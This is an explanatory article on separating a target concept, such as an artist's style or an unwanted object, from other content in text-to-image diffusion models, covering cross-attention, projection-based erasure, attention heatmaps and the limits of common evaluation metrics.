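# Separating a target concept from style and other content in text-to-image diffusion models

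## How a prompt becomes an image, and what it means to separate a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. By training on very large collections of captioned images, it learns to reproduce painters' styles, cartoon characters, famous faces, everyday objects and ways of drawing. A company that runs such a model may need to change only one of these, for example to stop the model from imitating a living artist or drawing a character that somebody owns. Retraining the whole model for every request costs too much. Less expensive edits exist, many of them a few lines of linear algebra, but they tend to affect other concepts too. An edit aimed at Van Gogh's style often changes Monet's as well.

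A concept is anything a user can request in a prompt and see in the image, such as a character, an object or an artist's style. The target concept is the one the editor wants to change or remove, and a retained concept should look the same after the edit. Content is what an image depicts, including its subjects, objects and layout. Style is how the image depicts that content, through colour, brushwork, texture and, in some styles, shape. Two concepts are entangled when changing the model's representation of one also changes the other. Unwanted change to a retained concept is called collateral damage.

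### From words to a picture

Much of the research on concept editing uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes its basic design. A text encoder converts a prompt, such as "a flower in the style of Van Gogh", into vectors. A denoising network uses these vectors to generate a compressed form of the image, which a decoder converts into pixels.

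The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker at the front and fills the remaining places with end markers, up to a fixed length. Stable Diffusion takes this encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The encoder returns one vector per token, called the token's embedding, which it computes from that token and the ones before it. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only the last token of "Van Gogh", which is "gogh", to represent the painter, because its embedding includes information from all the tokens before it. In this prompt, those tokens include "flower", so the vector for the painter's name already depends on the subject before image generation begins. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for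 Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) rejected swapping one word's vectors for another's because the embeddings of neighbouring words already contain information about the word being replaced.

The picture starts as random noise. Stable Diffusion does not work on pixels but on a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers into which an encoder network can compress an image and from which a decoder can recover it. During training, the system takes the latent of a captioned image, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and adjusts the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ so that it predicts the noise:

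$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $c$ holds the token embeddings. To make a new image, the system starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise that the network predicts, typically over 30 or 50 steps in research on erasure. One pass through the decoder then produces the finished image of the flower. No term in the loss separates the painter from the flower. The network does well whenever its prediction fits the image and caption as a whole, and any regularity in the training pictures can help it do so.

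Stable Diffusion also uses classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The system then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the image follows the prompt more closely. The combined prediction is $\epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$, where the guidance scale $w$ is around 7.5.

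### Cross-attention

The denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at several resolutions. The prompt enters it through cross-attention layers, 16 of them in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each layer has its own learned matrices. One matrix turns the image features at each position into a query, and these queries form the rows of $Q$. Two others turn the token embeddings into keys and values:

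$$K = W_K c, \qquad V = W_V c, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. Consider one position in the latent, somewhere in the petals. The layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every token's key, which gives one number per token, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep the numbers in a moderate range. The softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. As *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) puts it, each position gets a probability distribution over the tokens. Finally the layer adds up the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. The petals might draw half their mixture from "flower", 0.3 from "gogh" and the rest from the other tokens. Since the weights must sum to one, lowering the weight on "gogh" raises the weight on something else, so even a crude edit to one word changes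 what the others contribute.

The output of such a layer is an activation. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that a layer's keys and values depend only on the prompt and stay the same at every denoising step, while its activation also depends on the queries, and so on the image so far. This difference matters for every method that edits these layers, because an editor can compute the value vector for "gogh" from text alone but has to run the model to see its activations.

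The same algebra holds in larger U-Nets. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, built a successor to Stable Diffusion with a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, count 19 million parameters in the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in those of SDXL.

Keys affect only the attention weights, which determine how the values are mixed. Tewel and colleagues therefore interpret keys as a "where" pathway that governs the image's layout, and values as a "what" pathway that governs the appearance of each region. Many later methods adopt this interpretation. Under this interpretation, an editor who wants to remove a painter's look but keep the composition should edit the values and leave the keys unchanged.

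This division of roles between keys and values is a heuristic, and there is evidence against taking it literally. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to guess a word from its attention map alone (the weights it received across the image). Given ten animals or ten colours to choose from, the classifiers recognised "sheep" 98% of the time and "orange" 93%. A map of where a sheep is shows the sheep's outline, which could explain the first result, but a colour has no outline. In a second test, they generated an image from a new prompt but used the attention maps from the old one. When they did this in every layer, a black car would not turn coral, although a coral car can occupy exactly the same position. If the maps held only positions, the new value vectors should have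 been enough to change the colour. However, the maps come from queries as well as keys, so the colour may have reached them from the image side, and the experiment does not prove that the keys themselves store it. *LumiX* (2025) divides the roles differently: keys and values both carry appearance, and queries carry the spatial content. Where style words and content words act therefore has to be measured, which the next section takes up.

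### Attention within the image, and newer designs

In the U-Net, a self-attention layer comes before each cross-attention layer. It uses the same formula but computes queries, keys and values all from the image features, so each position uses information from other positions and no text enters directly. Liu and colleagues found that self-attention maps contain mostly layout and outline; their classifiers could rarely identify colour from them. These layers also matter for details that the prompt leaves open. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, gave the model vague prompts, such as "a photo of a person", and tested how well a simple classifier could predict from different layers which option would appear in the image. The classifier did better after self-attention than after cross-attention. An edit confined to cross-attention may therefore have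 only an indirect effect on details the prompt does not name.

Newer models often replace the U-Net with a transformer. Some, such as PixArt (examined in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026), keep self-attention and cross-attention separate. Others, such as FLUX, put text and image tokens through attention together, so that each can draw on the other. The text vectors then change as the image develops, so an editor can no longer compute a fixed value vector for "gogh" in each layer from the prompt alone. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) could not extend a measure of entanglement from Stable Diffusion to FLUX, because FLUX has no separate cross-attention block on which to compute it.

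### Two goals that pull against each other

An edit has to suppress or change the target and leave the retained concepts alone. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this with two conditions. For every prompt that requests the target, the probability that the image shows it must be at most a small $\delta$. For every prompt that requests a retained concept, the distribution of images must stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original model's.

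Either condition is easy to meet alone, because returning a grey square for every prompt would erase Van Gogh's style, and leaving the model unedited would preserve Monet's. Real methods fall between these extremes, often close to one of them. Moon and colleagues used an automatic detector to compare several methods on artists' styles. In the unedited model, the detector found the target style in 65.5% of the images that should have shown it, and the styles meant to be kept in 63.6% of theirs. Receler reduced the target style to 3.3%, but the kept styles also fell, to 28.7%. CURE held the kept styles at 58.7% but left the target at 42.7%.

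Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the same pattern with objects. They tested thirteen methods on five targets (horse, dog, cat, bear and castle). The most aggressive, STEREO, removed the target from 99.8% of images whose prompts named it, but kept only 18% of the original model's accuracy on closely related concepts, such as a donkey when the target was a horse. SEOT kept 85.1% on related concepts, but the target still appeared 24.5% of the time when a prompt only hinted at it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. Averaged over the five targets, no method scored both above 90% on removal and above 80% on related concepts.

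They argue that no algorithm can fully avoid this. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the target's activations that fall in a region other concepts also occupy. If a thorough erasure has to move every activation in the target's region by at least $\Delta$, then other concepts must move by at least $\kappa\Delta$ on average. Their estimates of $\kappa$ range from 0.27 for castle to 0.89 for dog, and STEREO's score on related concepts falls as $\kappa$ rises, from 32% to under 2%. The argument assumes that an activation in the shared region has to move whether a horse prompt or a donkey prompt produced it. The bound would not apply to a method that could tell the two apart by some other signal. They also tested only objects, so the bound is a conjecture for styles. Overlap between concepts is still the clearest available explanation of why the two goals conflict.

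### Two measures and their blind spots

According to the survey in *Erasing with Precision* (2025), most work on erasure reports a CLIP score, an FID, or both.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns the image into one vector and the text into another, and the score is their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the measure to grade image captions, multiplies the cosine by 2.5; papers on erasure usually multiply it by 100. After an erasure, a lower score on the target means that less of the target is left. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines only between about 0 and 0.4, so Novello and Tonello's reduction of SDXL's score for Van Gogh from 33.81 to 30.00 is sizeable. The score doesn't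 show which part of the prompt is missing from the image, because CLIP represents the whole image as a single vector. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) also argues that CLIP's training lets dominant attributes crowd out the others. A low score for "a flower in the style of Van Gogh" could mean that the brushwork has gone, or that the flower has.

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two sets of images. A standard image-recognition network, Inception, converts every image into a feature vector, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two resulting clouds:

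$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Many papers test image quality by computing FID between generated images and real photographs. Comparing images from the original and edited models, as *TRCE* (2025) and others do, is more useful for measuring preservation, and a lower FID then means less change. This comparison can reveal damage that a CLIP score on the target misses. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) report in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that negative prompting, which uses guidance to steer away from a named concept, lowers Picasso's CLIP score more than their own method does, but raises FID above 90 for several other painters. Their method keeps FID below 8 for those painters.

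FID compares only the means and covariances of image features across two sets, so it doesn't measure how any particular image changed. An edit could turn every picture into a different one and leave those statistics the same. FID also depends heavily on the number of images used. In *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), the same unedited model scores 115.27 against a set of 480 photographs and 21.32 against a set of 10,000. FIDs from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

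### Orthogonal projection, with two small vectors

Most edits in this field work by splitting a vector into two parts. Real value vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. In this invented example, the value vector for "Van Gogh" is $t = (3, 4)$ and the one for "Monet" is $v = (5, 0)$. The first axis represents painterly structure that the two artists share, such as visible strokes, and the second represents whatever is specific to Van Gogh. Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so their cosine is $15/25 = 0.6$. They partly overlap, as the vectors for two painters usually do.

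A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few chosen directions. The orthogonal projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in it, and the remainder is at right angles to it. For a subspace with a single direction, here Monet's, the formula is

$$\mathrm{proj}_v(t) = \frac{\langle v, t\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v = \frac{15}{25}\,(5, 0) = (3, 0)$$

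and the remainder is $(0, 4)$. The vector for Van Gogh is thus the sum of a part it shares with Monet and a part of its own. The shared part accounts for $9/25$, or 36%, of its squared length, which is the square of the cosine. *RASteer* (2026) splits a target's direction in the same manner and uses the same fraction to measure how far the target overlaps with the retained concepts. With several directions the recipe hardly changes. One collects perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix $U$; the projection of any vector $x$ is then $UU^\top x$, and the remainder is $x - UU^\top x$. Several methods erase a concept by keeping only such a remainder, among them AdaVD, which applies the operation to value vectors.

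The example is simpler than a real model in two ways. First, $v$ lies entirely on the shared axis, so Monet has no component of his own. Second, the axes are labeled, whereas in a trained network nobody knows in advance which directions represent brushwork in general and which represent Van Gogh. An editor has to estimate them from anchors, which are example prompts or concepts that stand for what to remove, keep or substitute. If Monet is not among the anchors, the calculation cannot count what he shares with Van Gogh as something to keep.

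## Where style words and content words act in the image

Anyone who runs the model can record how much cross-attention weight a prompt word receives at each position and draw the result as a heatmap over the finished image. In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) used these heatmaps to compare content words with style words in paintings generated by SDXL. For "A painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style", the weight for "giraffe" fell mostly on the animal and the weight for "Analytical Cubism" mostly on the rest of the canvas. They reason that the model may keep content and style apart if most paintings show this pattern, whereas heavy overlap would suggest that it entangles them.

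### How to build and compare heatmaps

The heatmaps come from DAAM, a method that Tang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *What the DAAM* (2022). Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which run the attention calculation side by side with their own learned matrices, and different layers work at different resolutions. DAAM enlarges every map of a word's weights to the size of the image and adds the maps up:

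$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{t,\,i,\,h} \tilde{F}^{(i)}_{t,k,h}(x,y)$$

Here $\tilde{F}$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ from head $h$ of layer $i$ at denoising step $t$. Rescaling $D_k$ to run from 0 to 1 and keeping only the positions at or above a chosen threshold $\tau$ gives each word a region with a hard edge.

Tang and colleagues tested these regions on 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, in which they outlined by hand the objects named in the prompts. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. At $\tau = 0.4$, their best setting, DAAM scored 0.65 for common objects in images made from ordinary captions, whereas marking the whole picture as the object would have scored 0.20. This test cannot be applied to the heatmap for "Rembrandt",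 because a style has no outline to draw.

Ferrara and colleagues computed the IoU between the content word's region and the style word's region. That number means little alone, because in some images every word's region is large. As a baseline, they averaged the IoU over all pairs made of one of these two words and one other word from the prompt, such as "giraffe" with "painting" or "Cubism" with "of". Their measure is the gap between the two:

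$$\Delta = \mathrm{mIoU}_{B} - \mathrm{IoU}_{CS}$$

If the regions for "giraffe" and "Dürer" had an IoU of 0.15 and the baseline pairs averaged 0.50, $\Delta$ would be 0.35. A positive value means that content and style overlap less than words in that prompt generally do.

### The results for 16,000 prompts

The prompts combined 80 everyday objects from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) from WikiArt, an online art archive. Each pair went into four templates: "a painting of a cow in the Rembrandt style", "a Rembrandt painting of a cow", "a cow in the Rembrandt style" and "a cow with Rembrandt style". SDXL generated images from the resulting 16,000 prompts, using 30 steps for each image.

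Content and style overlapped significantly less than the baseline at every threshold, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. With so many prompts, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the p-value. A difference of 0.64 standard deviations is moderate and allows for many exceptions.

The choice of template made little difference, which is mildly surprising. Embeddings carry information forward from earlier words, as *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) also explains, so one might expect the area where "Rembrandt" acts to match the cow more closely when the word comes after "cow" in the prompt. This mixing apparently has little effect on where the words act, though it may still affect what they contribute there.

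The choice of words mattered much more. These are the highest and lowest averages that Ferrara and colleagues report:

| | Highest mean Δ | Lowest mean Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | giraffe 0.43, banana 0.39, sheep 0.37 | hot dog 0.04, bed 0.04, person 0.03 |
| Artists | Dürer 0.35, Sargent 0.33, Dalí 0.29 | van Gogh 0.12, Kirchner 0.09, Rembrandt −0.07 |
| Movements | New Realism 0.39, Rococo 0.38, Minimalism 0.35 | Abstract Expressionism 0.11, Expressionism 0.09, Baroque 0.07 |

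Animals score high, perhaps because a giraffe stands out from its background more than a bed does. In the low-scoring examples, Ferrara and colleagues saw subjects that blended into their surroundings, so $\Delta$ may partly measure composition. They also conclude that figurative movements score higher than abstract ones, but their own averages fit this poorly. Baroque, which is figurative, comes last, and Minimalism, which is mostly abstract, comes third. Rembrandt, the lowest-scoring artist, was a Baroque painter, so both low scores may have the same cause.

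The baseline is also open to doubt because it includes words such as "a" and "of", whose heatmaps have no obvious meaning. $\Delta$ falls whenever their overlap with the other words falls. The averages for single words give only $\Delta$, so "person" may score 0.03 because people and styles share pixels, or because the baseline is low in pictures of people.

### Styles that bring their own subjects

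The study takes its title from one of the exceptions. For "A cow with Rembrandt style", SDXL painted a cow wearing clothes, and the region for "Rembrandt" included the clothes. A carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly depicted women, came with a female figure beside it. Neither prompt mentioned clothes or a woman. (Objects can also appear unrequested when a prompt has no style word at all, which is the subject of the next section.)

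Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to the training data, suggesting that a subject that appears often enough with a style may become part of the style. This fits the training loss, which does not separate style from subject. If most pictures captioned "Kirchner" show women, the network can predict the noise in them better by associating the name with women as well as with his line and colour, so prompting with the name comes to produce both. Someone who then erases "Kirchner" from the model also reduces its tendency to draw women, and has no obvious way to tell which part of the change was style.

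Their account works less well for "Rembrandt" combined with "person". This pairing had a positive $\Delta$, which they describe as rare for Rembrandt and attribute to his many self-portraits, since these would pull the weight of "Rembrandt" towards faces and bodies. But the weight of "person" should fall there too, so the overlap should rise and $\Delta$ should drop. The explanation could still hold if the two words divided the figure between them, because where most of a face's weight goes to "Rembrandt", little is left for "person". Positive values may not be very rare for Rembrandt either. His scores have a mean of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so about a third of his prompts would have a positive value if the scores are normally distributed.

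*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for the role of training data. In the study, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced versions of Warhol's *Marilyn Diptych* when prompted for his style, and sometimes replaced the requested content with an artist's usual subjects. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could also imitate the painter Greg Rutkowski, while version 2.1, whose training data reportedly excluded his work, could not.

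Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, captured an artist's style without using the artist's name. They trained a small network on hundreds of one artist's works, all captioned "A painting". The network learns an offset to add to the U-Net's innermost features so that the model generates images in that artist's style. When they trained it on Nicholas Roerich, who painted mostly mountains, it turned a landscape of trees and fields into mountain-like shapes. The word "Roerich" cannot have caused this. If nearly all of the training pictures contain mountains, the pictures alone don't show whether the peaks belong to the style or to the subject. Lee and colleagues want their method to change shapes to some extent, because many painters do, so it is debatable whether Roerich's mountains count as style or subject.

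### Separate regions, shared directions

Even a perfect heatmap would show only where a word acts, because value vectors play no part in the attention weights. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024), in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, derived a formula that makes this explicit. Under some simplifying assumptions, the similarity between the attention maps $A_i$ and $A_j$ of two tokens in one head is

$$\cos(A_i, A_j) \approx \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(k_i - k_j)^\top M\,(k_i - k_j)\right)$$

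where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the embeddings from which the head computes its keys, and $M$ combines the head's learned weights with the covariance of the queries. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar maps. Kim and colleagues confirmed this tendency in generated images, though it weakened in later denoising steps. The formula contains no value vectors, so a low overlap cannot reveal whether two words' values have anything in common.

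Erasing a concept from value vectors, as AdaVD does (a later section describes it), can damage another concept whose vector shares a direction with the erased one, but overlap in the image does not necessarily cause damage. Take the two vectors from the previous section, and let $(5, 0)$ be the value vector for "giraffe" and $(3, 4)$ the one for "Dürer". Suppose that every position on the animal puts all its weight on "giraffe" and every other position puts all its weight on "Dürer", so the IoU of their regions is 0. The cosine between the vectors is still 0.6, so deleting Dürer's direction from all value vectors also removes 36% of the squared length of the giraffe's. Now suppose instead that both words have equal weight everywhere and that Dürer's vector is $(0, 5)$. The IoU is 1, but deleting Dürer's direction leaves the giraffe's vector unchanged.

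A heatmap may also miss some of the places where a word acts. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded whole prompts, replaced all but a few of the resulting vectors with padding, and generated images from what remained. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that uses CLIP's text encoder, they found most of the prompt's meaning in one special token, while the vectors for individual words were weak. The word "Dürer" may therefore affect a picture partly through a token that its heatmap leaves out. Their main results, from FLUX, which uses a different encoder, are more encouraging for separation. The vectors for one item in a prompt produced another item from the same prompt in only 11% of 15,950 pairs. Those items were mostly objects and their attributes, and they did not examine artists' styles separately.

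Summing attention over all heads can also hide differences between them. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a mouse among office objects and got both a rodent and a computer mouse. The attention weight for "mouse" fell on the rodent in the 30 heads most relevant to animals and on the device in the 30 most relevant to electronics, while DAAM's sum covered both. "Rembrandt" could likewise act on faces through some heads and on the background through others. When the model omits a requested subject, the map for that subject highlights irrelevant parts of the image, as in the missing frog example in *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). Ferrara and colleagues do not describe removing such failures from their 16,000 prompts.

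Changing part of the model and looking at the result gives more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues did a simple version of this by holding a scene's layout fixed and varying one adjective. The whole picture changed, including parts the adjective did not describe.

### Output-value circuits

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, intervened on the half of cross-attention that heatmaps leave out. After a head has mixed the value vectors, one more learned matrix, $W_O$, converts the mixture into a change in the image features. With the token embeddings as the rows of $c$, a head's full contribution is

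$$\Delta z = A(z, c)\; c\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights, and $W_{OV}$ is the output-value circuit, which maps text to visual features. Because $W_{OV}$ stays fixed after training, one can study it without generating images.

To find the directions that matter for a concept, they applied singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

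$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part acts as a channel that takes the dot product of a text vector with $u_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the direction $v_i$ to the image features. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 195 cross-attention heads and, by Bae and colleagues' count, 12,480 such channels.

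They then took pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged each prompt's token embeddings into one vector, $\bar{c}$, and gave every channel a score:

$$s_i = \sigma_i\left(\langle \bar{c}_{\text{concept}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar{c}_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\right)$$

A channel with $\sigma_i = 2$ whose dot product rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when "Van Gogh" is added to the prompt would score 1. They ranked all channels in the model by the absolute value of this score and treated the top 10% or 20% as specific to the concept. The high-scoring channels were not simply the strongest ones. Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso also had different patterns of scores within the same heads.

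Multiplying the selected channels by a factor $\alpha$ weakens or strengthens the concept, and $\alpha = 0$ removes the channels entirely. Bae and colleagues found this more precise than scaling whole heads, which changed other attributes of the picture along with Van Gogh's style. Removing the top 15 to 20% of channels eliminated a concept from their example images, but removing more than 30% could damage image quality. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, 20% of the channels is about 2,500 directions, so these subspaces are small only relative to the whole.

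Their most telling experiment for style did the reverse, keeping only a concept's channels and setting the rest to zero. The model then produced patterns of colour and texture with no scene for Van Gogh and Picasso, glowing outlines for neon light, and complete human figures for nudity. This is causal evidence that at least some of what a painter's name contributes can exist without a subject, and that the model may encode content more holistically than style.

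Bae and colleagues compared the top 10% of channels for different concepts using Jaccard similarity, which is IoU applied to sets of channels. Most pairs scored low, but the painters Van Gogh and Monet overlapped visibly. Two random selections of 10% would score about 0.05. Some of the painters' overlap may come from the prompts. Adding "in Van Gogh style" to a prompt adds "in" and "style" as well as the name, and averaging over tokens blends their effects. If the Monet prompts had the same form, these shared words would contribute to both painters' channel scores.

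All of this evidence on style consists of example images and plots. Bae and colleagues report no CLIP score for Van Gogh after removal, and no measure of how well Monet's style is preserved. They report benchmark figures only for nudity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the top 20% of channels deleted. On I2P, a set of prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, the share of images with nudity fell from 25.0% to 4.2%. On the hardest set of adversarial prompts it fell from 97.9% to 41.1%, whereas RECE, a method that edits the cross-attention weights, reduced it to 10.5%. For nudity alone, they also looked up which words in CLIP's vocabulary lie closest to the selected directions, and found "nude" and "naked" near the top. These results are a poor guide to style because the isolated channels for nudity and for painters produced such different images.

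Concepts also spread more widely in SDXL, where Bae and colleagues had to remove 20 to 30% of the 83,200 channels to suppress one concept. Isolating a painter's channels in SDXL would directly test whether the style has absorbed the painter's subjects. If Raphael Kirchner's channels alone produced women, as the nudity channels produced human figures, deleting them would remove the women along with his line and colour.

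## Content that appears without being named in the prompt

Stable Diffusion almost always includes a pillow when prompted for "a photo of a bed", whichever random noise it starts from. Kirchner's name similarly brought women into the picture, but this prompt names only an object and no style. Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for removing such extras in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*. Their other examples include Steve Jobs's glasses and Charlie Chaplin's moustache. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this object hallucination and gives the example of a horse that consistently appears with a rider.

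Newer models also add content that the prompt doesn't name. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 pairs of a prompt and something FLUX often adds to the image, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom". The paper also cites reports that writing "without" or "no" before a word can make that thing appear more often. Weakening the word "moustache" in a prompt that names Charlie Chaplin doesn't do much to remove the moustache either, because the attention map for "Charlie Chaplin" already covers it.

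### The delta vector

Koh and colleagues therefore edit the word that brings the unwanted content. To remove the pillow, they encode "pillow" on its own and take its embedding, a list of 768 numbers, as the delta vector $\delta$. If the unwanted content takes several tokens, they average them. They then add a multiple of $\delta$ to the embedding $e_w$ of "bed". Since a cross-attention layer computes values and keys by matrix multiplication, the effect on each is simple:

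$$W_V(e_w + \alpha_v\delta) = W_V e_w + \alpha_v W_V\delta, \qquad q\cdot W_K(e_w + \alpha_k\delta) = q\cdot W_K e_w + \alpha_k\, q\cdot W_K\delta$$

Here $q$ is the query at one position. A negative $\alpha_v$ subtracts the pillow's value vector from the bed's. A positive $\alpha_k$ adds the pillow's key vector to the bed's, so positions where a pillow would appear attend more to the word "bed".

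The method keeps "bed" and inserts an altered copy beside it, with $\alpha_k = 1.3$ for the copy's key and $\alpha_v = -1.3$ for its value. The two then compete for attention. As an invented example, if "bed" has an attention score of 2 at a position where a pillow would form, and $\delta$ alone scores 1, the copy scores $2 + 1.3 = 3.3$. The softmax gives the copy 79% of the weight the two words share, so the mixture is the bed's value vector minus 1.02 times the pillow's. On the bed frame, where $\delta$ might score −1, the copy gets 21% of the weight, and only 0.28 times the pillow's vector is subtracted. The method can therefore subtract more of the pillow where one would form, without anyone marking the location.

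Both changes are necessary. Changing only the keys lowered the CLIP score for the unwanted content from 17.60 to 17.53, changing only the values lowered it to 17.08, and changing both lowered it to 16.17. If only the keys change, the copy receives most of the attention in the pillow's region but still contributes the usual value vector, which includes the pillow. If only the values change, the original "bed" still receives most of the attention in that region.

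The subtraction also removes whatever "pillow" and "bed" have in common. With the vectors from the first section, subtracting $(3,4)$ from $(5,0)$ gives $(2,-4)$, so the value on the shared first axis falls from 5 to 2. Ko and colleagues avoid this by subtracting only the part of the unwanted vector at right angles to the wanted one, which would give $(5,-4)$. They apply this to the text's contribution to the image features in FLUX. Without the projection, their images broke down into noise before the unwanted object disappeared. In their study, participants selected every image that lacked the object and still fitted the prompt. The method scored 70.8%, and the runner-up, an image editor, scored 52.0%.

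### Keeping the rest of the image

An altered embedding can affect any position that attends to it, so Koh and colleagues blend the edited image with the original at two points. Inside the cross-attention layers, they discard the smallest 35% of the differences between the edited and unedited outputs. They also keep the original latent and replace its values with edited ones only where the altered embedding receives at least 30% of its maximum attention and the change is among the largest 10%.

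The supplement to their paper evaluates the result with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1, and BRISQUE, an automatic estimate of image quality on which lower is better. SEGA, a rival that steers the predicted noise, scores 0.755 on SSIM and 17.43 on BRISQUE, better than the delta method's 0.697 and 17.82. The supplement nevertheless describes the delta method as better than the competing baselines on both. However, SEGA leaves most of the unwanted content in place, which makes preservation easier.

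### The benchmark and its scores

The benchmark has ten pairs, with 100 images for each: Steve Jobs and glasses, camera and lens, radio and dial, Superman and cape, backpack and zipper, bed and pillow, bicycle and pedal, shirt and button, candle and candlelight, and rhinoceros and horn. In many pairs, the second item is part of the first, and a rhinoceros without a horn is a more unusual request than a bed without a pillow.

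To check that the pairs are entangled, Koh and colleagues compared the end marker's embedding for "bed with pillow" with the one for "bed":

$$\text{disentanglement ratio} = \frac{\|f(e_{\text{bed with pillow}}) - f(e_{\text{bed}})\|}{\|e_{\text{bed}}\|}$$

where $f$ converts an embedding into a key or a value. If "bed" already implies a pillow, naming the pillow should change little. Averaged over layers, the ratio for keys was 0.79 for "bed" and 1.13 for "thing", and all ten pairs showed the same pattern. The control is weak, though. "Thing" means so little that almost any added noun might change it more than it changes "bed". Comparing "bed with pillow" to "bed with giraffe" would have been more informative.

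Among the baselines, negative prompting replaces the empty prompt in guidance with the unwanted word. Prompt-to-Prompt reduces the word's attention weights, and SuppressEOT (called SEOT in the first section) weakens the unwanted content in the word's embedding and in the end markers. Inst-Inpaint edits the finished image by following an instruction.

| | CLIP score for unwanted content | FID from unedited images | Detector score | Participants' choice |
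|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.60 | 0 | 0.314 | – |
| Negative prompting | 16.46 | 40.34 | 0.265 | 4.5% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 18.34 | 9.65 | 0.392 | 2.2% |
| SuppressEOT | 18.41 | 45.89 | 0.389 | 1.4% |
| SEGA | 17.16 | 15.34 | 0.298 | 3.5% |
| Inst-Inpaint | 17.14 | 47.50 | 0.220 | 1.9% |
| Delta vector | 15.92 | 87.34 | 0.113 | 86.5% |

The detector detects the unwanted object, so a lower score is better, and its results are the clearest evidence that the method works. Prompt-to-Prompt and SuppressEOT scored worse than no edit, possibly because both need the unwanted word in the prompt, usually after "without".

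Koh and colleagues count a higher FID as stronger suppression, whereas a lower FID is better when it is used to measure preservation. By their measure, a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would score very well. When they tried to remove the colour yellow from a particular toy duck, Inst-Inpaint had the best FID (279.61, against 118.26 for the delta method) and the best CLIP score because it removed the duck as well. Only 0.75% of participants preferred its result. The 50 participants were asked which image suppressed the content best, so their votes don't measure preservation either.

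The supplement also applies the method to style, removing "Vincent van Gogh style" from prompts such as "The Starry Night by Vincent van Gogh". It reports success "to some extent" but shows only example images and includes no check on other painters.

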